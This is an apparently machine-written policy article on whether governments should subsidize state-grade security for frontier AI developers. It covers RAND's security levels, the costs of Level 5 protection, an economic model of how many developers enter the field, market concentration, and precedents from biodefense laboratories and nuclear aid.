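# Government-subsidized security for frontier AI developers: effects on entry, theft and racing

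## The proposal and the claims about it

Government-subsidized security for frontier AI developers is a proposal for a state to supply, free or below cost, part of the protection that these companies need to keep their most capable models from foreign intelligence services. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the most capable level. Protection against the strongest states is expensive, and some of it cannot be bought. Supporters expect a subsidy to keep the field open to smaller developers that could not pay for such protection themselves. Critics expect it to lead to more organizations holding dangerous models, more targets for spies, a faster race and officials choosing which developers are in the field.

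### What a thief would take

During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until a model handles its training data well. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. The US research organization RAND compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the report that supplied most of the vocabulary in this debate. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A thief who has the weights needs only chips and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

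The money a thief saves by stealing a model's weights is probably the smaller part of the gain. A developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse a request, watch for abuse and close an account, but it cannot do any of this with a stolen copy, nor can it recall the copy. Thiergart (2025) added in *Security*, a conference talk, that whoever steals the weights can also remove the safety training added before release. The value of a copy also rises as models take over AI research. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argued in an August 2026 report that a foreign state holding the weights of a model able to do that research could use it to train the state's own models. Rivals can already learn a good deal by training a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, but IFP considers the weights far more valuable.

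Developers have other secrets besides model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how behind a model, which are found in code, messages and people's heads, and some of which can leak in a short conversation. Security designed to protect one very large file does little to protect this knowledge. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding its own copy is pointless. The dispute over subsidies is therefore mostly about weight holders, organizations that keep a copy of unpublished frontier weights.

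### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover, and estimated which classes of attacker could use each. Probably only leading state services could use eight of them. The researchers used this work to set five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Each level has a list of measures that builds on the level below.

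| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, two independent layers of defense |
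| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The attacker at Level 4 and Level 5 may be the same intelligence service, and the difference is how much it will spend on this one target. RAND defines Level 5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations at that level. The experts agreed closely about the bottom two levels and much less about the top. Some thought the Level 3 measures would already hold against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Level 5 is best read as an informed judgment about what would probably work. In 2024 RAND added that nobody could reach it yet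 and that reaching it would likely take help from the national security community, so the idea of state assistance was there from the start.

Companies were well below the highest level. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3, with perhaps a few starting on Level 4. This was one well-placed person's guess, since the companies do not publish this information. In August 2026 IFP still held that AI companies could not stop a well-resourced state from stealing their weights.

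### What Level 5 takes to build

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that Thiergart helps lead, began work in March 2025 with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard. The draft is meant to protect against an attacker with about 1,000 people, knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. State-grade security is protection meant to withstand such an attacker.

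In their design, all work on protected models happens on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller sealed networks that each occupy a single site, and only machines in an enclave handle the weights. Code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters an enclave, and researchers cannot program interactively inside. Hardware limits the speed of the line out of each enclave, and this limit is meant to hold even if every other defense fails. The draft sets no figure, but as a hypothetical example, if the weights fill two terabytes and the line carries one megabit per second, a thief using the whole line would need about six months to copy them. The limit works only while the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave.

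A model on such a network cannot serve customers over the internet. Training across several sites may be impossible, because anything too big for the slow connection has to be moved on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best models would be valuable for internal use.

The buildings follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken shell, normally without windows. Shielding blocks faint electromagnetic emissions that an eavesdropper could use to reconstruct data. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and no wireless device may operate inside.

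An AI accelerator, the specialized processor that runs a model, also has to prevent even its host computer from accessing its memory, encrypt what it sends to neighboring chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell generation still relies on the host's main processor for part of this, and commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security claims.

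Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. These staff fill out a private version of the US government's background disclosure form, and both they and their references are interviewed. They repeat the screening every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the job.

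Very little of this can be added late. Shielding should go into the walls during construction, and chip makers settle security features before a design goes to the factory, so a developer that wants them has to ask years earlier. The draft therefore covers only the items with long lead times. The task force wants companies to have the option of Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that automated AI research will probably arrive before Level 5 does if nothing changes.

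Level 5 security could come sooner for sites that only run finished models. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND argues that builders could start on such sites now with proven technology, which partly supersedes its 2024 verdict. Because the sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and strict limits on physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training a frontier model at Level 5 remains harder.

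### What a state has that a company lacks

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for IFP by Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, explains why companies do too little to guard their property even though they have good reason to. A company bears only a fraction of the harm from a security breach. If a foreign intelligence service plants a back door for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company will also fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not.

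More money would help with that, but governments hold some of what developers lack, most clearly threat intelligence. Spy agencies may learn which foreign service is targeting which company, and how. Nevo proposes regular and emergency warnings to developers, along with faster security clearances so that someone at the company can lawfully read them.

Vetting staff is similar. Private employers can search only the sources open to them, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such vetting can ever be enough against a state. Nevo wants government agencies to develop the screening, with exemptions from employment law if necessary, and cites the US nuclear regulator as a precedent.

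The state also has classified expertise and technology, including anti-tamper techniques that the US government has been reluctant to share and encryption devices that only the government and its contractors may use. It employs people who specialize in breaking into well-defended places. Under Nevo's plan, the National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and deception, and the owners would have to fix the weaknesses these agencies found. Finally, Nevo proposes protected sites in the form of government-owned data centers, which public and private partners would run together on the model of the US national laboratories, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

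Few developers might accept government protection, though, if it came only on the usual terms, because those terms may suit the industry badly. Thiergart warned that security clearances take too long, that many of the researchers are not US citizens, that strict compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much, and that frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert to work beside a data center.

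### Four forms of subsidy

People who argue about subsidized security often have different things in mind, and the differences matter because each form lowers a different cost.

Government advice and intelligence make it easier for companies to know what to defend against. Warning one more company costs the state fairly little, and the company still pays for its own walls, chips and guards. IFP's August 2026 report calls on the FBI, the NSA and the CIA to provide this kind of help by tracking espionage against AI companies and improving the companies' counterintelligence.

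With shared services, the state does work that each developer would otherwise need its own team for, such as screening staff, staging mock attacks, auditing code or testing chips. Small companies gain the most from sharing these fixed costs, which are largest relative to their size. The services are limited by a shortage of experts, because a government cannot quickly hire more people who have carried out operations against foreign states, whatever its budget.

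Financial support includes grants, contracts and favors that are worth money. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes faster permits for very large AI sites and help with financing their power plants, in return for security commitments from the companies. Thiergart suggested tying cheaper electricity to a security level. Financial support helps companies buy protection that is sold on the open market, but it doesn't get them clearances or classified techniques. As a side effect, a company that would have bought the protection anyway can spend what it saves on training.

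Hosted secure compute means AI chips in a government-run or government-hardened facility where developers train or store models. It can spare a developer the largest fixed cost and years of waiting, because the facility already exists. The modest version is a pilot cluster like the one IFP proposes, to which a company could transfer weights that turned out to be unusually sensitive. In the ambitious version, developers train there from the beginning, and the security subsidy starts to look like a subsidy for computing power. Britain already offers a subsidy of that second kind. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million hours of chip time, some of them from startups that are building frontier models. The fund's offer doesn't include state-grade protection, but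 a protected version would presumably attract many applicants too, and the facility's operator decides who gets a place.

### A chain of four questions

The dispute grew partly out of an older one over whether Western countries should merge their leading AI efforts into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considered that question for AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability. All else being equal, a single project would be easier to protect. But the US government might provide or mandate strong security for several projects, which would weaken one of the main arguments for merging. Whether this would work out well depends on four questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier. If a subsidy brings in no new developers, there is much less reason to worry about theft and racing or to hope for a more open field.

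Supporters of the subsidy think the cost of security shuts out capable newcomers and that help would let them in. Critics fear it would bring in organizations that would otherwise never have held dangerous models.

Views differ on whether more developers would mean more theft. One view is that several developers with state-grade protection would be safer than a few with today's security. The opposing view is that each additional developer holding model weights adds staff, suppliers and buildings, and a thief needs a security failure in only one of them.

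Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether subsidized security would make developers race harder, meaning move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might get there first. Optimists argue that a developer whose weights are secure can slow down, and that rivals also compete on safety and scrutinize one another. Pessimists argue that each new developer gives all the others another reason to hurry.

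A government could offer protection to any developer that meets published conditions. But if it ran short of vetters, experts and secure sites, it could end up choosing national champions, companies that a state favors over their domestic rivals for strategic reasons.

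## Whether cheaper security brings in new frontier developers

A security subsidy can bring in only those developers that the cost of security was keeping out. Their number depends on how that cost compares with what a frontier developer spends on chips, power and staff, and on whether small developers pay for strong security today, which most don't.

### The rest of the bill

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg estimates that the record has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending and computing power. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on the limits of national AI capability, gives projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027.

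The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A newcomer that knows what worked can skip many failed experiments, so catching up costs much less than leading.

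The accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares, show what staying at the frontier costs. Its half-year compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra puts that expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as in the same period of 2025. Anthropic also spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer, according to R&D World. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Some of this money pays for serving customers, so the totals overstate what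 a newcomer would need to train one good model.

Developers that don't rent data centers must also pay for their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at nearly $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive. Energy costs much less. In a 2024 breakdown of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and only 2–6% to energy.

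### What Level 5 might add

Nobody seems to have published a price for Level 5 security at a single developer. There are two rough figures, and both need care.

Nevo puts the cost of full-scale Level 5 data centers at tens of billions of dollars. An ordinary one-gigawatt site costs about as much, and Nevo doesn't separate the cost of the chips from the cost of securing them. Much of the money may therefore pay for things a developer would have to buy anyway.

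The other figure is a guess by Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that Level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's total spending. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, but said that the estimate wasn't well calibrated. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, or nearly $40 billion a year. If security takes a third of the total, it costs half as much as everything else together, which for Anthropic would be almost $20 billion a year. Guards, shielding, interviews and encryption devices seem unlikely to cost that much.

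The guess fits budgets at the time better than it fits current ones. Half of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 is $2.5 billion. If security is mostly a fixed cost, that amount per year would now be about 6% of Anthropic's compute bill.

The cost of delay can give a low estimate of what Level 5 security would cost. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center, a size they consider too small for frontier training now. Each year of delay in opening cost the owner about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's lifetime value, which was more than the cost of doubling the electricity price. Assuming that building to Level 5 delayed such a site by a year, the owner would lose that amount in addition to paying for guards and other security. Shielding and interlocking doors would raise construction costs,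 but computing equipment makes up the large majority of the capital cost.

Published cost figures for Level 5 security range from about half a billion dollars for one modest site to several billion a year for a large developer, and tens of billions for facilities including their chips, so any single number would be a guess.

All of these figures leave out the research time lost to security. People get less done when they can't program interactively beside the model or reach the internet from the machines they work on. The state can pay for secure buildings and staff screening, but it can't restore that time, and speed may be a small developer's main advantage.

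### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small developer

A foreign intelligence service decides how much to spend on stealing a model's weights based on what they are worth, regardless of the developer's size. A developer with 300 staff and a model as good as OpenAI's therefore faces the same thieves as OpenAI, and needs the same isolated network, kind of building and mock attacks.

Some security costs grow with the company. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded enclosures for the racks that process protected models, so more racks need more shielding. Each connection between sites needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, and each additional person with access needs vetting. But the company must have most of the design in place before it can train its first model inside it.

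Suppose Level 5 costs any developer $1 billion a year. That would add 2.5% to the bill of a company that spends $40 billion on computing, but it would triple the bill of a startup that spends $500 million.

Small buyers also have less influence over the design of the chips that Level 5 depends on. A chip maker has much more reason to listen to a customer that orders a million chips than to one that orders a few thousand or hasn't been founded yet. A government that negotiated for all developers at once would help newcomers at little expense.

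Public funding for security has expert support, but for reasons other than bringing in new developers. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people in industry, government and research to rank possible measures, and joint public and private investment came sixth in importance. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that its advice could enlarge Irregular's market. RAND had independent reviewers check it for that reason. The paper argues that hostile states are more than any single company can handle and that some protection has no commercial justification. Those are reasons to protect existing developers whether or not new ones enter.

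### An illustrative example of free entry

A simple economic model of market entry shows when cheaper security changes the number of developers. Its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose *n* identical developers share a market of size *A*, and each earns *A*/(*n* + 1)² before fixed costs. The formula comes from the standard textbook case of firms that sell the same product and each decide how much to sell. Every additional firm lowers the price and takes customers from the others, so earnings per firm fall from *A*/4 with one firm to *A*/9 with two and *A*/16 with three.

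Each developer pays a training cost *F* and a security cost *S*. Newcomers keep arriving as long as the next one could still cover *F* + *S*. Setting earnings equal to costs and solving for *n* gives

*n* = √(*A* / (*F* + *S*)) − 1,

rounded down, because a fraction of a firm can't enter. The table takes *A* = 400.

| Case | Training cost *F* | Security cost *S* | Developers that enter |
|---|---|---|---|
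| Expensive training, developers pay for security | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Expensive training, free security | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| Cheap training, developers pay for security | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cheap training, free security | 5 | 0 | 7 |

When training is expensive, three developers earn 25 each, which exactly covers their costs. A fourth would reduce each developer's earnings to 16, which doesn't cover even the cost of training, so free security brings in no new developers. The state spends 15, and each of the three existing developers gains a profit of 5.

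When training is cheap, security is half of each developer's costs. Five developers can cover those costs, but a sixth would lose money. If the state pays for security, the market has room for seven. The state then spends 35 to secure all seven developers, and the subsidy has added two.

Before rounding down to whole firms, free security multiplies *n* + 1 by 1/√(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of security in a developer's total costs. If security is a tenth of costs, *n* + 1 grows by about 5%, which will seldom add a firm. If Ladish's guess of a third is right, it grows by 22%, which would add a sixth developer to a market that could just support five but would not add a fourth to one that could just support three.

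The subsidy would also do less to encourage entry over time if training costs kept growing faster than security costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites growth of about 3.5 times a year in the cost of final training runs since 2020. Security costs would have to grow at a similar rate to remain the same share of the total, which could happen if thieves spent more on attacks as models became more valuable.

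The model leaves out factors that affect entry. Developers differ, and one with an unusual method or a cheap source of chips might enter where an average one would not. Developers also enter while making losses. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than two and a half times its revenue, and its investors were betting on a much larger market later. A larger *A* supports more firms only if costs stay the same, and developers that expect a larger market tend to spend more on training. If the market and all the costs in the first row of the table quadruple, the model still gives three developers.

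### Whether small developers pay for security at all

Anthropic is the obvious example of a newcomer that reached the frontier, and security costs did not stop it, as it grew first and paid for security later. According to Ladish, its security team had two part-time members in 2022. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen people and was about to double.

It could do this because no one required it to do otherwise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most measures to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Developers set their own security standards. Anthropic's standard for its more capable models covered attacks by criminals, its own staff and untargeted state programs, but not attacks that a state designs for one target, according to quotations in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic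 said it expected to need a higher standard later. Nevo writes that in 2025 Google DeepMind planned to reach only Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

In the United States, the arrangements were still informal in August 2026. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

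Without a mandate, a small developer can underspend on security, so a subsidy removes a cost that the developer wasn't paying. In the cheap-training case above, suppose each developer spends 1 on security instead of the 5 that good protection costs. Seven developers enter. If the state then offers full protection for free, those seven are better protected, which may be worth the money, but no new developers enter.

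A mandate changes this, because if the law requires every developer to spend 5 on security, two of the seven can no longer cover their costs. A subsidy that pays for the required protection keeps all seven in. Supporters who say subsidies preserve competition are usually comparing a subsidized field with one in which every developer must pay for strong security itself, while critics who fear a crowd of new weight holders are comparing it with today's field. Both comparisons can be valid, and the two sides disagree partly about whether a mandate is coming.

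There are serious proposals for a security mandate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a path on which security requirements become stricter and more formal as models improve, and companies near the strictest level get help from their own countries' intelligence agencies. RAND found that the bodies that impose security rules on other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and chemicals, did so because they believed the market would not supply enough protection. A mandate could also arrive piecemeal. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends attaching security conditions to the approval of AI infrastructure and using government purchases to reward secure products. A startup that wants defense contracts may face such a requirement long before a general law exists, and free protection would then save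 it money.

A mandate's effect on entry also depends on how it defines its targets. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues lets each organization set the level of capability at which a model needs Level 5. If a law copied that, a small developer could set its threshold high. If officials set the threshold instead, the developer could avoid the expense by training models just below it, but would then stay behind the frontier.

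Even without a mandate, a subsidy affects which developers survive. Free protection removes the disadvantage a careful company has when its rivals spend less on security. It helps a company that had already decided to pay for security, and it might save one that would otherwise have sold itself to a larger rival.

Developers that publish their weights do not need to protect them. They still have reason to guard their unpublished methods and to keep saboteurs away from training data, but this costs less than Level 5 security. The cost of protecting weights therefore does not keep these developers out, and a subsidy does little to bring them in. A subsidy could, however, affect whether they publish. If a mandate covered only unpublished weights, a poorly funded developer could avoid the cost by publishing. Free protection would remove that reason to publish, so some developers might keep their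 weights private instead. The number of developers holding private weights would then rise even if no new developers entered.

### How concentrated the field is now

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. US antitrust agencies regard a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the industry.

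| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

By this measure, developers are the least concentrated part of the chain. But the measure covers which models customers use, and a customer can use a good model that is a year behind the best. It doesn't count the companies that can train at the frontier, and a security subsidy might change that number. CNAS looked at the business rather than the index and saw meaningful concentration among model developers, as well as among suppliers of chips and data centers.

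Small new developers would barely change the index. If one won 1% of all use, drawn from the others in proportion to their shares, the index would fall from 1,150 to about 1,128.

### The competition case for a wider field

The argument for more developers doesn't depend on the index. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from the finding that large firms mostly improve their existing products, while small firms are more likely to invent something that disrupts the market. Large firms may also withhold inventions. AT&T's Bell Labs had an answering machine but held it back for fear of harming the telephone business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license its patents for free, and innovation that built on them outside telecommunications rose by 15%.

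Corrigan also makes a national security argument. A handful of companies that all build ever-larger language models in much the same way will share weaknesses and blind spots, a condition Corrigan calls a digital monoculture. A foreign rival with a different approach can surprise them all. Corrigan thinks a more varied field might have produced an American counterpart to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models surprised these companies in 2025.

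More competition pushes firms to innovate at first, but too much of it reduces the profits that fund research, so innovation follows what economists call an inverted U. Nobody knows where on this curve frontier AI lies. Anthropic had a small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 despite very large sales, which might suggest that the leading developers have little profit to spare. But according to Sacra, that quarter included about $2 billion in one-off charitable matching costs.

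Potential newcomers can also do some good without entering, because incumbents have to behave as if any outsider that could start at short notice might do so. Level 5 security makes the threat of entry less credible, because a developer whose venture fails can't recover what it spent on shielded walls and early chip orders. A secure facility that developers could rent would turn much of this spending into a running cost, but outsiders would still need chips for the threat to work.

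### Capital and chips as the limit

The counterargument to the competition case is that factors other than security keep the field small. Corrigan's own policy goals concern competition among computing providers, fairer conditions for building models, and open channels for selling them. Cheaper protection for model weights would help a little with the second goal and not with the other two.

A newcomer would struggle to match what the largest companies spend on computing. The largest US technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's listing documents, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Saving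 even $2.5 billion a year on security wouldn't let a startup match that spending, and Anthropic could pay the same sum out of its reserves for decades.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more than a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the frontier developers together don't use most of it. A newcomer with enough money can therefore buy or rent chips, if it can wait for the power supply. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may increase their share rapidly over the next few years, which would leave less for others.

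Hosted secure compute could change this, because it lowers the larger cost. In the expensive-training example, suppose the state pays for security and also supplies half of the computing. *F* falls from 20 to 10, *S* falls to 0, and the market has room for five developers instead of three. Free security alone added no developers. A government site that already has power would also spare the developer the wait for power, which costs more than $500 million a year for each 100 megawatts in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

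Whether newcomers enter then depends on how much computing the state provides. The small pilot site in Nevo's plan would only run finished models, so it wouldn't help a newcomer make one. Only the full-scale facilities would help with that, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that subsidies for data centers have to be very large before they make much difference.

British startups asked for 67 million hours of chip time when Britain offered free computing. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which was running an estimated 100,000 chips in December 2025, could have supplied that in about four weeks if the chips were comparable.

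## What happened when governments paid to protect other dangerous technologies

No government has yet paid for state-grade security across a whole field of AI developers. But governments have paid for the safe handling of deadly pathogens, nuclear technology and nuclear weapons, and there are rough counts of the institutions or states that had each of them. The number of American laboratories equipped for deadly pathogens rose steeply after the anthrax letters of 2001. Scholars disagree about whether civilian nuclear aid led more states to seek the bomb. In the former Soviet Union, American money helped to secure nuclear weapons while the number of states with long-range nuclear weapons on their soil fell from four to one.

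### American laboratories after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Federal health officials decided that the country had too few secure laboratories for developing vaccines and treatments, and Congress paid for more. New biodefense research received about $1 billion a year, according to the Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009).

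American laboratories work with pathogens at four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for germs that spread through the air and can kill. Staff enter through two self-closing doors, and air flows inward to keep germs from drifting out. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola and requires a separate building or isolated zone with its own air supply, where staff wear pressurized suits or work through sealed cabinets. These levels mainly guard against accidents. To prevent theft, separate rules require any institution that holds an especially dangerous "select agent" from an official list to register, write a security plan and submit everyone with access to an FBI check.

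For most of the preceding fifty years only two institutions had Level 4 laboratories: the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. There were five such laboratories before the 2001 attacks. By June 2009 seven were operating, and GAO expected 13 once those planned or under construction opened. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes 2007), testimony to Congress by GAO's chief technologist, had given a total of 15, including laboratories that had not yet opened.

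There are far more Level 3 laboratories. The table shows GAO's figures for those on the CDC's register of select agents and for the office that inspects them.

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions with Level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People approved for access to select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Inspecting office's budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

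The number of laboratories more than tripled, but the number of institutions grew by only 61% and the number of approved people by 24%. The average institution went from about three laboratories to nearly six. Much of the growth therefore came from existing holders that expanded. The number of holders rose, but by less than the tripling of laboratories suggests. Record keeping may also explain some of the growth. Full registration became compulsory only in November 2003, so late registrants may have raised the early counts, and in 2008 the Department of Agriculture transferred eight institutions to the CDC's register.

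Public money was clearly a large part of the reason the number of Level 3 laboratories grew. GAO (2007) lists federal awards to two universities for national laboratories and to 13 more for regional ones. Registered Level 3 laboratories at universities rose from 120 to 474, the largest increase of any sector. State public health laboratories at Level 3 went from 69 to 139 in the two years after the attacks, and the states paid for them with public health preparedness funds. By contrast, the Department of Agriculture's register, which covers diseases of animals and plants, had 290 Level 3 laboratories in 2004 and 281 in 2008. A program aimed at medicines for people would have affected those laboratories less.

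The spending was meant to add laboratories, so this case can't show that a subsidy for protection adds holders by accident. It does show how easily a government can lose count of them. GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies, and none was responsible for tracking how many high-containment laboratories the country had. Each agency had built what its own mission seemed to need and Congress would fund. More than seven years after the attacks, GAO found no government-wide estimate of how many laboratories the country needed. It was still calling for a national strategy in 2014, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

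Inspection did not keep up either. The number of registered Level 3 laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 in 2004 to almost 49 in 2008. Nobody had evaluated how this affected the quality of oversight, but an incident at Texas A&M University suggests how much inspectors could miss. A worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from an experiment in February 2006. Inspectors visited 13 days later and missed the infection because the worker had no symptoms yet. The university did not report it for a year, until a watchdog group found it in documents released under Texas law.

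It is less clear that new laboratories are more dangerous than old ones. Rhodes told Congress in 2007 that the risks would be greater at new laboratories with less experience. GAO reported more cautiously in 2009 that nobody knew how the two compared. Of the four incidents it reviewed, one happened at the CDC and another at Fort Detrick, the country's two oldest Level 4 institutions.

### A suspect inside an existing laboratory

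The Fort Detrick incident was the anthrax attack itself. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked there for 28 years, as the only culprit. Ivins had died of an overdose a week earlier, so no court ever tested the evidence. The Justice Department (2010) closed the case, finding that Ivins had acted alone. According to its summary, quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), investigators had "conclusively determined" the role of a single batch of spores that Ivins kept.

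The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the laboratory work. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI had correctly identified the strain, and genetic tests were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask. But some of the mutations found in both the flask and the letters might have arisen independently, a possibility that investigators had not rigorously explored. Someone would also have had to grow at least one more batch from the flask to produce the spores in the letters.

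The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt and did not examine the ordinary police evidence. The FBI replied in a Justice Department statement (2011) that the investigation as a whole had identified Ivins and that science alone rarely solves a case. The official account is therefore plausible but unproven.

If the FBI is right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, the worst known misuse of a high-containment laboratory came from a government employee at one of the best-established sites. Ivins kept a security clearance during the investigation and passed a lie detector test about the attacks. The flask of anthrax spores he managed originally held a liter of liquid with about 30 trillion spores. Anyone with access could have taken some and topped up the liquid with water, and GAO reports that normal counting error would have hidden a loss of up to 5%, or more than a trillion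 spores. GAO also notes that he would be the only rogue insider in some 60 years, among several thousand people with the same opportunity. The risk per person is therefore small, but the total risk grows with the number of people who have access.

Having more laboratories also makes a theft harder to trace. Fort Detrick had shared the strain in the letters with laboratories around the world, so the FBI had to collect samples from many of them for comparison. Intelligence officials told GAO that after another such attack they would need to know about every high-containment laboratory in the country, including unregistered ones, because a scientist could easily carry a small sample to one and grow it there.

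### Civilian nuclear aid and the spread of weapons

From the 1950s the nuclear powers helped other countries build reactors and train physicists, usually in return for a promise of peaceful use. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether this help led to weapons, using a new dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received aid were more likely to start weapons programs and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Brief case studies of India and Pakistan supported these results. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear aid is free of it.

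The main explanation is that a country with trained physicists and a working reactor needs less time and money to build a bomb. A crisis may therefore persuade it to build one, even if the same crisis would not have justified starting from nothing. Critics expect more frontier developers if a state lowers their costs, for the same reason.

Suppliers did not choose aid recipients at random, though. A companion study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), found that suppliers offer help for strategic reasons. If they favor partners in dangerous regions, those partners may want a bomb whether or not they get help, and that danger would explain part of the apparent effect of aid.

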